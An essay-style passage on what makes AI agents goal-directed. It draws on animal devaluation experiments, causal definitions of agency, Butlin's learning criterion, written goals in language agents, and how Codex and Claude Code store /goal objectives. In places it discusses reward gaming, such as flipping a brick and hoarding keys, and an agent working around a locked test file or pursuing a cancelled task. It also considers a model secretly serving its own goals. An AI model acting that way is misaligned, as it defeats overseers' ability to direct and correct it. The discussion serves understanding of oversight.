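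*GOALIATH*, a paper on goal-directed behaviour, cites two criteria that Cecilia Heyes and Anthony Dickinson proposed for calling an action goal-directed. The animal must show that it knows how its behaviour relates to the outcome (the belief criterion) and that it in some sense wants that outcome (the desire criterion). Devaluation changes how much the animal wants the outcome, but it can affect its behaviour only if the animal also has that knowledge.

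Practice can turn goal-directed actions into habits, but the amount of practice alone doesn't determine whether it will. Bouton and his colleagues trained rats to press a lever during a 30-second tone. After 66 sessions and about 1,054 rewarded presses, devaluing the reward still reduced the pressing, so it had not become a habit. Rats that can press at any time may form a habit after about 360 rewarded presses. The rats trained with the tone did form a habit when every tone brought a reward, rather than half of them. By analogy, a long training run wouldn't show that an AI agent's behaviour had become habitual.

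Manusky, Green and colleagues (2026), in *Goal-directed actions and habits in head-fixed mice*, combined devaluation with an intervention in the brain. Their mice pressed a lever for a chocolate or vanilla drink, some with two days on the main training schedule and others with seven. Before each unrewarded ten-minute test, a mouse had 45 minutes of free access either to the flavour it had worked for or to the other one. The researchers calculated

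$$D = \frac{n_{\text{devalued}}}{n_{\text{devalued}} + n_{\text{valued}}},$$

where $n_{\text{devalued}}$ is the number of presses after the mouse had drunk the flavour it worked for, and $n_{\text{valued}}$ the number after it had drunk the other. A mouse with 20 and 60 presses would score 0.25, while a score of 0.5 means that devaluation made no difference. Across 27 mice, those with less training pressed significantly less for the devalued flavour, and those with more training showed no significant difference. When the researchers suppressed activity in the dorsolateral striatum, a region already linked to habits, the heavily trained mice became sensitive to devaluation again. The behavioural test had identified the habit, and the intervention identified a part of the brain on which it depended.

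An animal or person may also fail the test because the devaluation didn't work. Vázquez-Millán, Martínez-López and colleagues (2026), in *The evaluation of devaluation*, suspected this had happened in earlier experiments where people ate a food until they were full and then kept pressing keys to earn more of it. Some may still have wanted the food for later. They used money instead of food, so that the devalued outcome meant a financial loss. Most of the 107 students they analysed then behaved in a goal-directed way, and habit-like responses were more common among those who had misunderstood the devaluation instructions. Turner and Balleine (2023), in *Stimulus control of habits*, note that psychologists lack an equally established test for detecting habits directly. Insensitivity to devaluation is therefore weak evidence that an action is a habit, and even weaker evidence that a trigger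 causes it.

Nor does passing the test prove that an agent plans ahead. *Predictive representations* (2024) describes agents that store predictions of which states follow from which. Such an agent can calculate the value of a state as

$$V(s) = \sum_{s'} M(s,s')\,R(s'),$$

where $M(s,s')$ is how often it expects to visit state $s'$ after $s$, with later visits counting for less, and $R(s')$ is the reward there. If the reward for reaching the pellet drops from 1 to 0, the value of pressing the lever drops at once, without any search through possible actions. If the lever now leads somewhere else, $M$ is out of date and the agent has to relearn it. Even so, this agent stores what an outcome is worth separately from what leads to it, so $R$ is a fair candidate for the location of its goal.

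### Combining goals with new knowledge

Abel and Ho describe two properties of goals that explain why devaluation is informative. Goals control behaviour rationally, by directing an agent towards actions likely to achieve them, and they combine with other representations. For example, a runner who already wants to avoid injury will add stretching to her routine when she learns that doing it regularly helps. Abel and Ho don't offer these properties as necessary and sufficient conditions for having a goal.

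Their example of a rat and three cheeses shows the difference between combining goals and combining behaviours. The rat's goal is to reach a big cheese and a small blue one in one situation, and the big cheese and a small pink one in another. It has a good route for each. Averaging the routes might send it straight to the big cheese, missing both small ones. If it combines the goals and then works out a route, it can collect all three.

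A coding agent is in a similar position when the developer adds, "and don't edit the test files." An agent that combines the two goals can look for a fix that satisfies both, while one that only blends two trained routines may satisfy neither.

### Applying the tests to a thermostat

Turning a thermostat's dial up by one degree makes the room settle about one degree warmer, so the set point makes a specific contribution to the temperature. It is less clear whether it does so through different behaviours. With the dial at 72, the heater runs in a cold room, stays off in a hot one, and runs for longer if somebody opens a window. The set point represents a room at 72 degrees if these are different behaviours, but not if they are varying amounts of one behaviour, like a heart beating at different rates. The case for representation is stronger for a device that can both heat and cool, because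 its switch treats heating and cooling differently.

Ward's nearest example is the Watt governor, which regulates a steam engine with spinning arms that adjust a valve. She denies that the angle of the arms represents the valve's opening, because the arms can move the valve only through one mechanical linkage. But if we take the outcome to be a steady engine speed instead, the governor achieves it by sometimes opening the valve and sometimes closing it, which again raises the question of how to count behaviours. Whether the angle counts as a representation can therefore depend on which outcome we pick as well as on how finely we divide behaviour.

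Devaluation hardly applies to a thermostat. If the occupant has a fever and would now prefer 65, the heater keeps the room at 72 until somebody turns the dial, which replaces the target rather than changing what it is worth. The thermostat can't combine its set point with new knowledge either, so if someone reverses the wiring, it keeps switching the heater the wrong way. The signal that switches the heater on is only a trigger, and the set point at most represents an outcome in Ward's sense, without the flexibility that Abel and Ho associate with goals.

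### Applying the tests to the written goal

The coding agent's goal text passes Ward's test more easily. Changing "all the tests" to "the login tests" changes what the agent brings about, and the same sentence can lead it to edit code in one project and install a missing package in another. Ward makes a similar point about a flashing yellow traffic light, which drivers can respond to by slowing down, listening for other cars or holding a foot over the brake. But both the light and the sentence depend on an interpreter. The sentence can be a goal representation even if the network that processes it never forms one of its own.

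A developer can approximate devaluation by withdrawing a request. *When Users Change Their Minds* (Zhang, Cao and colleagues, 2026) simulated conversations in which users replaced or withdrew requirements before the model gave its final answer. On 125 tasks, the mean score was 0.778 when the final request arrived in one message and 0.469 when the model had to work it out from a conversation with changing requirements. The mean was 0.734 for conversations with as many turns but no changes, so length explains little of the loss. All eight models in the study's main comparison produced fewer fully correct answers when requirements had changed.

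The model had trouble partly because it had to work out which requirements still applied. This is more like incomplete devaluation than habit. In one comparison, giving the model the correct final requirements along with the conversation raised the score from 0.367 to 0.549. That was still well below 0.778, so uncertainty about the current request can't fully explain the problem. But we can't tell from these averages whether an abandoned requirement caused any particular error.

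Agents that use websites also sometimes fail to adjust to new instructions. In *DynaRev*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) built 181 tasks in which the user revises the request while the agent is working. Just after a revision, five recent models adjusted appropriately 66.8% to 69.4% of the time. Some revisions were conditional, such as allowing an overnight flight if daytime flights cost over $150 more, so the agent had to combine the request with prices it found. On the easier of the two task sets, four of the five models scored lower on at least one other type of revision than on conditional ones.

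Written goals can therefore redirect these agents without retraining, though not reliably. But withdrawing an instruction is a weaker test than devaluing an outcome, because the agent might just obey the latest message. In a stricter version, the developer would leave "make all the tests pass" in place and add a note elsewhere in the project that the company has abandoned the feature those tests cover. An agent that treats passing tests as a means to working software should then stop, or at least ask whether to continue.

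### Applying the tests inside the network

Suppose the network forms a pattern of activations when it reads the developer's sentence, and that pattern influences every later command. Experiments have to establish whether such planning states exist. To be a goal representation by Ward's standard, the pattern would have to lead to different commands in projects with different faults, but those commands would all have to result in passing tests. If researchers altered the pattern slightly so that it concerned only the login tests, the common result would have to become passing login tests. A pattern that only makes the model more likely to run the test command is a trigger, even if researchers can read the word "tests" from it. A pattern that keeps the model working on any task is more like the cerebellum's control of balance.

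A planning state could also represent an intermediate step, such as finding the faulty function, if it led the model to read an error message in one case and search the files in another. That step would be a means in Shea's terms, so locating the state wouldn't locate the agent's objective.

*When Can an AI Agent Serve as a Model of Human Psychopathology?* outlines a devaluation experiment for an artificial agent. Researchers would reward two identical copies for responding to cues, training one copy briefly and the other for much longer. They would then make an outcome worthless, either by setting its reward to zero in a separate phase or by telling the agent that it no longer has value, and test both copies without feedback. The paper considers the resulting behaviour weak evidence, because agents can solve such simple tasks in many ways and a language model's training text already describes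 habits. Silencing the pathway from cue to response would be more informative, if researchers could isolate it. If the agent then became sensitive to the outcome's value again, as the mice did, the pathway would be a likely source of the habit.

The two tests can give different results for the same state. Ward's navigation state would still represent the birthplace even if the animal kept returning after predators had moved in. An agent's planning state might likewise keep generating new ways to make the code's tests pass after the developer had cancelled the task. That state would pass Ward's test but fail the devaluation test. It should worry an overseer more than a trigger would, because the agent could work around obstacles.

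Just before the model requests the test command, its activations give a high probability to the command's first token. This state is the closest thing in the network to a motor neuron, and on most ways of counting behaviours it is a trigger. The random draw may sometimes select a different token, but chance variation isn't an adjustment to circumstances. The state could count as more than a trigger if two differently worded commands would run the same tests and it could produce whichever one works in the current folder. A developer reading the log would probably count both commands as one behaviour, "running the tests". By Ward's second reply there may be two, because the runtime executes different text in each case. Even then, the state would represent only that the tests run, not that they pass.

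## The view that the goal belongs to the process that adapts the policy

A network with permanently fixed weights can pass Ward's test, which requires only that one of the network's states can bring about the same outcome through different behaviours. On another view, the goal belongs to the process that selected those behaviours and would have selected others if those had stopped working. For most trained networks, that process is training, and the deployed network only carries out the behaviours that training selected.

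The case for this view starts with the difference between doing a job by luck and adapting when the job changes. A rock that happens to fit a pipe stops the water as well as a plug would. But it isn't trying to stop the water, because it would stay the same if the pipe were wider, whereas a plumber would fetch a bigger plug. In *Discovering Agents*, Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) contrast the rock with a firm that sets a price to maximise profit. If the firm learned that customers had become more sensitive to price, it would probably change its price.

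On this view, a frozen policy seems to be the product of a process that has a goal, rather than something that has a goal itself. In CoinRun, varying the coin's position during training produced a network that went after the coin, so the training process was sensitive to where the coin was. The original network was already frozen and ran past the coin. If the coin was the training process's target and the frozen network pursues neither the coin nor the end of the level, there is no need to decide which of the two a state in that network represents.

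### The mouse on the ice

Kenton and his co-authors turn this idea into an experimental procedure. Informally, they define an agent as a system that would change its policy if its actions affected the world differently.

The smallest example is a mouse on a strip of three squares. It starts in the middle and chooses left or right. The floor is icy, so the mouse reaches the side it chose with probability $p = 0.75$ and otherwise slips to the opposite side. The cheese is on the right with probability $q = 0.9$ and otherwise on the left. The mouse's utility is 1 if it gets the cheese and 0 if it doesn't.

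Three ordinary variables describe a single trial: the mouse's choice $D$, its final position $X$ and its utility $U$. Each has a *mechanism variable*, which sets how the ordinary variable depends on the ones that affect it. The mechanism for $X$ is the chance of slipping, the mechanism for $U$ is the chance that the cheese is on a given side, and the mechanism for $D$ is the mouse's decision rule. Lifting the mouse onto the left square in one trial changes an ordinary variable, while moving the cheese for all later trials changes a mechanism. A mouse that learns from earlier trials can learn about the second kind of change.

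If the mouse goes right, it gets the cheese either by staying on course when the cheese is on the right or by slipping when it is on the left:

$$P(\text{cheese} \mid \text{right}) = pq + (1-p)(1-q) = 0.675 + 0.025 = 0.70.$$

Going left succeeds 30% of the time. The experimenter then changes $q$ to 0.1, so that the cheese is usually on the left. Going right now succeeds with probability $0.075 + 0.225 = 0.30$. A mouse with a frozen policy still goes right and gets the cheese in 30% of trials, while a mouse that adapts switches to the left and gets it in 70% again.

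The advantage of going right over going left is $(2p-1)(2q-1)$. This is 0.4 in the original setting and changes sign whenever $p$ or $q$ crosses one half. Reversing the ice should therefore also make an adapting mouse switch, and reversing both the ice and the cheese should leave it going right.

To find out which variables affect which, the experimenter holds all the others fixed, varies one, and checks whether another changes. The mouse's decision rule turns out to depend on both the cheese and the ice. That doesn't yet separate what the mouse wants from what it merely uses, so Kenton and colleagues add tests that cut causal links:

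- To test whether position matters to the mouse for its own sake, the experimenter hands out cheese at random, wherever the mouse ends up. The mouse stops adjusting to changes in the ice, so position was only a means. Utility affects nothing further in the example, so there is no later effect for which the mouse could want it, and it counts as the objective.
- To test whether the choice is a decision, the experimenter puts the mouse on a random square whatever it chooses. A mouse that had been adjusting its choice in order to get the cheese now has no reason to adjust. If the choice still varied with the cheese's location, something else would be causing the variation.

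The procedure provably recovers the right diagram under five assumptions, including that agents always respond to a change in the best possible way and that they never switch between equally good policies for no reason. Real animals and training runs don't reliably meet either assumption, so the procedure could wrongly classify a slow learner as something that doesn't adapt at all, like a rock. The objective it finds is also a variable in the mouse's world, so a positive result would show that the mouse adapts to get cheese, but wouldn't locate a state in the mouse that represents cheese.

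### Thermostats and trained policies

If somebody changes a heater so that it cools the room, an existing thermostat keeps behaving as it did before, so Kenton and colleagues conclude that the thermostat isn't an agent. They do count the thermostat together with the process that created it as an agent, because its designers would have built it differently if they had known about the change.

They treat reinforcement learning similarly. Most trained policies would differ only if developers retrained them in a different environment, so the system that includes training is an agent, while the learned policy by itself "in general" is not. They admit that considering a system's origins may seem inconvenient, but they regard it as an insight that simple agents get much of their goal-directedness from whatever made them.

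Their analysis of recommender systems shows why a policy's origins can matter for safety. An earlier proposal was to reward a recommender for the clicks that a model of the user predicts, rather than for actual clicks, so that it would gain nothing by shifting the user's opinions. But developers usually fit such a model to past clicks. If people's opinions began to respond differently to recommended content, the click data would change, then the model, and then the policy that training produces. The whole system would be adapting to how it influences people, so by their test it would be influencing them in a goal-directed way. An engineer who examined only the finished policy wouldn't find that dependence.

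Assigning the goal to training is problematic because training has often ended by the time the agent acts. If a coding agent finds that a test file is locked, copies it elsewhere and carries on, its training run may have ended months earlier. If only the training process had a goal, nothing running on the developer's computer would have one, even though something there has just worked around an obstacle. Treating training as part of the system explains why the network has such abilities, but an overseer also has to know what the network will do with them now.

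### Systems with an actor and a critic

Many reinforcement learning systems have an *actor*, which chooses actions, and a *critic*, which estimates how much reward each action will bring. In the mouse's situation, a well-trained critic would estimate 0.3 for left and 0.7 for right, and the actor would pick right.

Kenton and colleagues analyse the two as separate agents. The actor's utility is the critic's estimate for the action it picks. The critic's utility is

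$$W = -(R - Y)^2,$$

where $R$ is the reward that arrives and $Y$ is the estimate for the chosen action. If the mouse gets the cheese after an estimate of 0.7, $W$ is $-0.09$. The critic adapts directly to changes in how actions affect the world. The actor adapts only because the critic's estimates change, so if somebody froze the critic and moved the cheese, the actor would keep going right.

Neither the actor nor the critic has high reward as its objective. The actor follows the critic's estimates and the critic tries to make them accurate, yet together they pursue reward. A simpler diagram in the paper treats the pair as one agent and shows its incentive to influence the world and the reward. The paper warns about a third diagram, which treats the critic as an agent and the actor as a passive part, because an analyst using it would wrongly conclude that the system had no incentive to affect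 its surroundings.

What counts as a decision therefore depends on which variables the modeller includes. In another of their examples, a designer draws a blueprint for a thermometer, somebody builds the thermometer, and its readings are correct or incorrect. With all three in the model, the blueprint is the decision and correct readings are the objective. If the modeller leaves out the blueprint, the thermometer becomes the decision, because a change in the temperature scale would have led to a different thermometer. If the modeller leaves out the readings instead, the blueprint is the decision and the thermometer is the objective.

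The same would apply to a coding agent. A modeller who represents the training run separately will find the adaptation there. If they instead treat the run as part of the deployed policy, they will find that the policy would have been different if other behaviour had made the tests pass, and will label the policy's outputs as decisions. The verdict on frozen policies therefore applies only when the modeller asks what the policy would do if the world changed after training.

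### Butlin's criterion

Patrick Butlin also connects goals with learning, but in *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals* (2022) he counts a system as an agent only if some of its outputs result from a learning process that is sensitive to *instrumental value*. Such a process uses information about how outputs lead to later inputs, and its function is to increase some form of feedback over whole episodes of interaction.

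Butlin developed this criterion because Dretske's theory seemed to count too much as action. AlexNet, a network from 2012, sorts images into 1,000 categories. It was trained by *supervised learning*, in which the feedback gives the right answer for each input. For each image, AlexNet assigned probabilities to the categories, and an algorithm then used the correct label to adjust its weights. AlexNet comes to produce "panda" because an internal pattern correlates with pandas, which satisfies Dretske's conditions for action. But its answer has no effect on which image comes next, and its training couldn't exploit such an effect if there were one. Butlin concludes that AlexNet has a function, as a heart does, but does not have a goal.

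Reinforcement learning differs because an action can be worth taking for what it makes possible later. One of Butlin's examples is DQN, a system that learned to play Atari games at a human level. It estimates the total future reward $Q(s,a)$ from taking action $a$ in state $s$, and corrects each estimate in the direction of the error

$$R + \gamma Q(s',a') - Q(s,a),$$

where $s'$ is the next state, $a'$ is the action with the highest estimate there, and $\gamma$ discounts later rewards. Take a coding agent that learns in this way. Reading an error message earns nothing, but it makes possible a fix that earns 1. All estimates start at 0, $\gamma$ is 0.9, and each correction removes the whole error. The first successful run raises the estimate for the fix to 1. On the next run, the error for reading the message is $0 + 0.9 \times 1 - 0 = 0.9$, so reading it now has a higher estimate than an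 action with an immediate reward of 0.5. The agent reads error messages because of what reading them leads to.

A learning system need not represent those consequences explicitly. In Monte Carlo control, a program follows a policy many times, averages the total reward that came after each action, and then favours the actions with higher averages. It stores no prediction of the next state, but Butlin (2023), in *Reinforcement learning and artificial agency*, still counts it as an agent because later consequences affect the averages. Butlin adds that systems that use a model of their environment to search ahead are capable of a further form of agency, acting for reasons.

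Butlin's criterion and the causal definition give different results for *bandit problems*. In these problems, named after slot machines, a program repeatedly chooses among options with uncertain payoffs, and its choices don't change the situation it faces next. Kenton and colleagues classify a bandit program as an agent because it would choose another option if the payoffs changed. Butlin says such programs are generally not agents, because they have no later inputs to influence. The mouse starts every trial in the middle, so a program that learned only the mouse's task would probably fail Butlin's test too.

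They also disagree about frozen policies. Butlin finds the position that a system stops being an agent when it can no longer learn somewhat attractive, but he rejects it because he thinks an account of agency should start from actions. He counts an output as an action if the right kind of learning explains why the system produces it. That explanation still holds after the learning has stopped, so on his account a network that acquired its behaviour through reinforcement learning still has a goal after its developers freeze it.

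For Butlin, whether a system is an agent depends on how it learned, so a network trained by supervised learning to copy DQN's every move would not be an agent. He accepts that Swampman, a physical duplicate of a person created by chance, would not be one either. He also says he isn't describing what it is for a person to have a goal in mind, or for an animal to act from a goal rather than a habit. A coding agent could therefore have a goal in his sense even if no state in its network represented passing tests.

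#### Language models and language agents

In his 2022 paper, Butlin argues that a language model with only pretraining is not an agent. When somebody uses the model to write a long text, each word becomes part of its next input, so it would be useful to choose words for what they make possible later. But in pretraining, the model was only corrected on its predictions of the next word in existing text. Its outputs didn't affect what it read next, so it couldn't learn to choose them for that purpose. A chatbot could be different if it predicted how users would respond, evaluated the conversations that might follow and chose its words accordingly.

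He returns to the subject in *The agency in language agents*. According to its abstract on PhilPeople, it isn't obvious that systems of this kind are agents at all, because they select outputs by querying language models. *Do Language Agents Have Wellbeing?*, a set of lecture slides that compares the paper with work by Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini, reports his verdicts on four kinds of system:

| System | Butlin's verdict | Reason |
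|---|---|---|
| Chatbot without fine-tuning | Borderline | Depends on whether it learns systematically from its context |
| Chatbot fine-tuned with human feedback | Agent, with a reservation | Reinforcement learning shaped its choice of tokens, but developers trained it on single prompts rather than whole conversations |
| Simulated townspeople with memories and written goals | Agent | Memory and reflection let it learn which outputs serve its goals |
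| Reflexion, an agent that evaluates its own attempts | Clearly an agent | Its designers built it to extract and use information about instrumental value |

Smallville is a virtual town with 25 characters. Its software regularly prompts a language model to draw conclusions from a character's recent memories, then adds those conclusions to the memory store. The model's weights can stay fixed throughout. If this process is what makes a character an agent, then the adaptation happens during use, in the combination of model, memory and program, and training is not the only process that the goal could belong to.

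### Two senses of adapting

People say that a system adapts when it does something new in a new situation. They say the same when it changes its rule for choosing what to do. The view that frozen policies have no goals depends on keeping these apart, and some variations on the mouse show how they differ. Suppose one mouse can smell which side the cheese is on and always goes towards the smell. Another does the same but reverses its direction if a sign reports that the ice now sends mice the wrong way. These are the percentages of trials in which each kind of mouse gets the cheese, once any learning has settled:

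| Mouse | Original setting | Cheese usually on the left | Ice reversed ($p = 0.25$) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always goes right | 70% | 30% | 30% |
| Learns again which side to choose | 70% | 70% | 70% |
| Follows the smell | 75% | 75% | 25% |
| Follows the smell and obeys the sign | 75% | 75% | 75% |

The mouse that follows the smell goes left on some trials and right on others, but its policy never changes. When the cheese moves, this mouse does better than the one that has to learn again. When the ice reverses, the same policy takes it away from the cheese three times out of four. Similarly, a thermostat copes with an open window but not with a heater that now cools.

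A fixed policy of this kind can produce much of the behavior that looks purposeful in a deployed agent. A coding agent that reads an error message in one project and installs a package in another may be following a single rule that maps contexts to commands. That is enough for Ward's test but not for Kenton's definition, which depends on what happens when the commands themselves begin to have different effects.

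The mouse that obeys the sign makes the distinction harder to maintain. Its policy is also frozen, but it responds correctly when its actions have new consequences because its inputs include information about them. The same issue arises in Kenton and colleagues' bandit example, where they treat the program's second-round policy as new because it depends on the first round's reward. One could equally describe the program as following a single unchanging rule that maps the whole record of past rounds to the next choice, and its behavior would be the same.

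### Adapting within a context

A language model's context is a record of this kind, and it can also include a sign. A developer might write, "The command that used to run the tests now deletes the build folder, so use the new one." If the model switches to the new command, it has responded to a change in what its actions do without any change to its weights.

A defender of the view can reply that training had already fixed the rule for responding to such messages. That is true, but the same objection would apply to people, since, as Butlin points out, every real capacity to learn comes from natural selection or design. Kenton and colleagues classify humans as agents because people usually change their behaviour when they hear that its consequences have changed, and note that natural language is an easy way to tell them. If this test is fair for people, it should also be fair for language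 models. Their conclusion about trained policies fits the game-playing networks of 2022 better than a coding agent that reads instructions.

Barandiaran and Almendros (2024), in *Transforming Agency*, would still resist calling such a model an autonomous agent. They argue that a language model isn't directly affected by its own activity and doesn't generate its own goals. The first claim is correct for the weights of a deployed model. It is harder to defend for the model and its runtime together, because the coding agent's commands and their results go back into its context and affect what it does next.

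Researchers call a language model's ability to do well on unfamiliar tasks without further training *in-context reinforcement learning*, a term that *When Do We Need LLMs?* (2026) traces to work from 2022. Typically, a program adds the model's past actions and rewards to the prompt and asks the model to choose again. *In-Context Reinforcement Learning under Non-Stationarity* (2026) surveys the case where the environment changes along the way.

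The results are mixed. *When Do We Need LLMs?* cites tests from 2025 in which language-model agents explored too little on bandit problems and simple games. They were biased towards frequent actions and towards greedy choices, meaning whichever option seemed best at the time. They sometimes failed to act on knowledge the model already had.

These weaknesses differ in what they imply about goals. A greedy mouse that has found cheese on the right may never try the left, so it won't discover that the cheese has moved. But the causal definition concerns only what a system does once it can respond to the change. Failing to act on available knowledge, like a mouse that reads the sign and goes the wrong way anyway, is stronger evidence that a model doesn't adapt. Newer models may do better, though, and games with numerical rewards differ considerably from repairing software.

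The experiments by Zhang and colleagues, in which simulated users changed their requests, don't settle the matter either, because they mostly changed what the user wanted, whereas this view concerns changes in what actions do. A closer test would swap the effects of two commands in a coding agent's project while keeping the weights fixed. Some runs would include a note about the swap, and in others the agent would have to discover it from the results. The experimenter could then apply the link-cutting test used with the mouse by telling the agent that nothing it does in this folder can affect the tests. If the agent had been choosing between the commands for their effect on the tests, the swap should no longer influence its choice. If it still switched commands, it might only be following the latest note.

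In some agents, the part that adapts is separate from the language model. *OLIVIA* (2026) describes a method in which the model's weights stay frozen while a small decision layer learns from feedback during use. The layer scores the actions available at each step, given the task and the history so far, and its scores change over a series of related episodes. On the causal definition, the policy adapts in this layer, even though the language model does most of the computation.

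Whether such a layer has a goal by Butlin's standard depends on its feedback. *OLIVIA* treats each choice as a contextual bandit problem. If the feedback depended only on each command's immediate result, the layer would learn which commands look good in which contexts, and it probably wouldn't have a goal by Butlin's standard. If the feedback instead depended on whether the tests eventually passed, the layer could learn to favour commands for what they make possible later, as Monte Carlo control does. An overseer could then change what the agent learns to pursue by changing that feedback, without retraining the language model.

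## The view that the goal is held in the text and program around the model

Most coding agents have no decision layer that learns during use, and a developer redirects them by changing a sentence that the runtime stores outside the network. On one view, a deployed agent's goal is also held outside the network, in its written objectives, task lists, memory files and completion checks. The network supplies the actions, much as a heater supplies heat to reach the temperature set on the dial.

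The argument for this view is that the model itself retains nothing about a particular task between calls. Perrier and Bennett (2025), in *Position*, describe language models as stateless because only the context carries the task from one call to the next. The weights also persist, but they are the same for every user, so they can't encode that a particular developer wants particular tests to pass. Anything that persists between calls and is specific to the job must therefore be stored outside the network.

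Perrier and Bennett argue that a system isn't an agent in the normal sense if its persistence depends on how somebody selects and summarises old text, because shortening or rewording that text can lose or reverse an earlier decision. This is a reason to doubt that such agents have stable goals, but if changing a stored sentence reverses a decision, the agent was relying on that sentence.

### Control on both sides of the Cartesian cut

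*The Cartesian Cut in Agentic AI* takes its name from Descartes' division between mind and body, but the paper makes no claim about minds. Its cut is between a *learned core*, the network, and the runtime, which enforces rules about permissions, retries and stopping.

Only text passes between the model and the runtime, some of it in formats that a program can parse. If the runtime allows three attempts at a failed command, the model can't take that limit into account unless the runtime writes it into the context. Similarly, the model's uncertainty about an edit can make the runtime handle it more cautiously only if the model expresses that uncertainty in words or through a request. Brains don't have this bottleneck, because signals about arousal, the condition of the body and errors in movement continuously reach the systems that choose actions, without first becoming messages.

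The paper calls control *exogenous* when software or people outside the model exercise it, and *endogenous* when the model's learned states do. It lists goal setting among the exogenous functions, along with permissions, memory storage, stopping, recovery and verification. The distinction concerns how an agent runs, not how developers trained it. Even if reinforcement learning has shaped every weight in a network, a program can still set the network's task and decide when it may stop.

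Designers can move control further from the model, towards people. In what the paper calls *bounded services*, a model plans, forecasts or checks, but people keep the authority to act. Such a system can still steer people through its advice, and people who rely on it may stop checking it.

Today's *Cartesian agents* mix the two kinds of control. Developers can quickly give an agent new abilities by adding tools, and they can log and restrict what it does. But a new prompt format or memory layout can change the agent's behaviour even when the task stays the same. A poorly designed runtime can also hide what a model can do until a minor fix reveals it, which makes safety tests less reliable.

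Designers can instead move control into the model and build *integrated agents*, which learn, from the consequences of their actions, when to stop, what to remember and how to recover. These agents should cope better with disturbances, but they are harder to train and give an overseer fewer settings to inspect or change.

The paper offers a theory of control, and a part can control an agent without representing its goal. A limit of 20 turns is exogenous control, but it does not represent an outcome the agent is trying to bring about. A runtime could in principle contain every permission and stopping rule while the network held the goal. The paper supports the view about goals only where the runtime holds a goal, such as a written completion condition.

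### Desires in readable files

The philosophers Simon Goldstein and Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini state this view directly in an essay for a contest on AI risk. They describe a *language agent* as a language model plus files that list its beliefs, desires, plans and observations in ordinary sentences. A sentence counts as a desire because of its *functional role*, meaning what it does in the system, and not merely because it is saved in the right file. The program gives the sentence to the model when the model makes plans, and those plans determine what the agent does.

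Their main example is Smallville, where each character starts with a written backstory covering its occupation, relationships and goals. When the model plans a character's next day, the program supplies the memories the model has scored as important. One character, Sam Moore, wakes up with the goal of running in a local election and spends the day asking his neighbours for their votes. Butlin also counts these characters as agents, but bases this on how they learn.

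Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini think written goals avoid problems that trained goals have. In one experiment, researchers wanted a learning agent to stack a red Lego brick on a blue one, and rewarded it for the height of the red brick's underside. The agent flipped the red brick over instead. A language agent could be given the instruction "Put the red Legos on top of the blue Legos." In another experiment, an agent trained where keys were scarce learned to collect keys as well as open chests, and it kept collecting them where keys were plentiful. A language agent that knows what keys are for should take only as many as it needs. To illustrate how much this might matter, Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini start from an earlier estimate of about 10% for the risk that humanity loses control of human-level AI with catastrophic results. Two versions of their calculation reduce it to 1.9% and 0.05%.

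The argument relies on the AI model's common sense to turn the sentence into a sensible plan. The instruction about the bricks is in a file, but it doesn't cover whether the agent may glue them together or take apart somebody else's brick model to get more. The AI model has to settle such questions, so part of what the goal requires comes from its weights.

Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini also consider the worry that an advanced model might have its own goals and plan a Valentine's Day party in a way that secretly served them. They reply that nobody tells the model its outputs drive an agent, and that it has no information about the program around it. Because its weights don't change during use, it could pursue a long plan only by leaving notes in the agent's memory, where people could read them.

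That reply suits Smallville better than current coding agents, because the tool descriptions in Codex's context give the model plenty of evidence that its outputs cause actions. Some of the memory is also unreadable. Vaughan (2026) points out in *Context Window Management* that users can't inspect the encrypted item Codex keeps when it shortens a conversation, though they can read Claude Code's summary. A more basic problem is that a tendency in the weights is present at every call, even if nothing in the notes records it.

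### A task list that stores the opposite

One counterexample to the argument uses a modified version of BabyAGI, an early language agent that works through a queue of tasks. Suppose a programmer changes the queue so that it saves the opposite of each task to a file, then reverses the task again when the agent retrieves it. If someone adds the task "Write a poem about existential risk", the file will contain "Do not write a poem about existential risk", but the agent will still write the poem, so anyone who reads the file will expect the wrong behaviour.

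The two philosophers accept the example and clarify that their claim allows the stored words to depart from their ordinary meanings. It requires only that each agent's program determines a translation from the stored words to what those words do, and that people can work out the translation by examining the program. In this example, the translation is to negate everything.

The stored sentence is a goal to write the poem because of how the rest of the system uses its words, just as the effect of a thermostat's dial depends on the wiring. An overseer could discover this by deleting "Do not" from the file and seeing that the agent stopped writing poems. The file would still be a good place to intervene, once she knew that its instructions had the opposite effect.

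Their reply works because the reversal is in the program, where an engineer can find it. If training had instead produced a network that treated certain instructions as their opposites, the file would be misleading and the program would look normal. In current agents, the runtime mostly passes the goal text along unchanged and the network interprets it, so most of the translation is in the weights, where nobody can simply look it up. A complete reversal seems unlikely, but it is easy to imagine a smaller shift, such as a network that treats "make all the tests pass" as "make the test command report success".

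### How Codex and Claude Code keep a goal

OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code both have a /goal command, but they divide the work differently. According to OpenAI's *Using Goals in Codex*, the runtime stores the goal's text as part of one thread, meaning a single session and its history, and records whether the goal is active, paused, complete or out of budget. When a turn ends and no other work or user message is waiting, the runtime can start another turn without being prompted. It doesn't do so if the last automatic turn used no tools, which prevents the agent from looping without progress.

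Willison, a developer who writes about AI tools, thinks the feature consists mainly of two prompts that the runtime inserts at the end of a turn, one for continuing and one for when the budget runs out. The continuing prompt directs the model back to the objective and requires it to check the evidence, such as changed files and test results, before declaring success. If the goal is to get a website's checkout delay below 120 milliseconds, cutting it from 180 to 135 should lead to another turn. The working model itself marks the goal complete, but only the user or the system can pause, resume or clear it.

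The wording of the goal seems to matter a great deal. *How we use /goal to find bugs in Patch the Planet* (2026), by the security company Trail of Bits, describes using the `/goal` command on heavily checked open-source software, including the programming language Rust. The command found every Rust bug the company submitted, but good results depended on the prompt, its scope and the number of outcomes per run. The view predicts this dependence, though the company did not run a controlled comparison of different texts.

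According to Anthropic's *Keep Claude working toward a goal*, Claude Code uses a separate evaluator model, Haiku by default, to judge whether the goal has been met. Anthropic says that after a dropped connection or an overloaded server, an interactive session retries up to three times and then pauses the goal. If the credit balance runs out, the runtime clears the goal. If the working model keeps answering the evaluator for several turns without using a tool, the runtime stops the loop but leaves the goal set. The runtime applies the same rules whether the goal is to fix tests or to write documentation.

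Claude Code can also hand part of a job to a *subagent*, another model instance with its own context. As Anthropic describes it, an ordinary subagent doesn't see the main conversation. The working model writes it a task message and gets a report back. Subagents can start further subagents, by default up to three layers below the main conversation. A model rewrites the task at each layer, so "make all the tests pass without editing the test files" might become "find out why the login test fails". Subagents usually receive the project's written instructions too, but the built-in subagents for exploring and planning start without them. Anthropic advises users to have any essential rule restated in the task message. Codex can also delegate, which Vaughan recommends to keep the main context from filling up.

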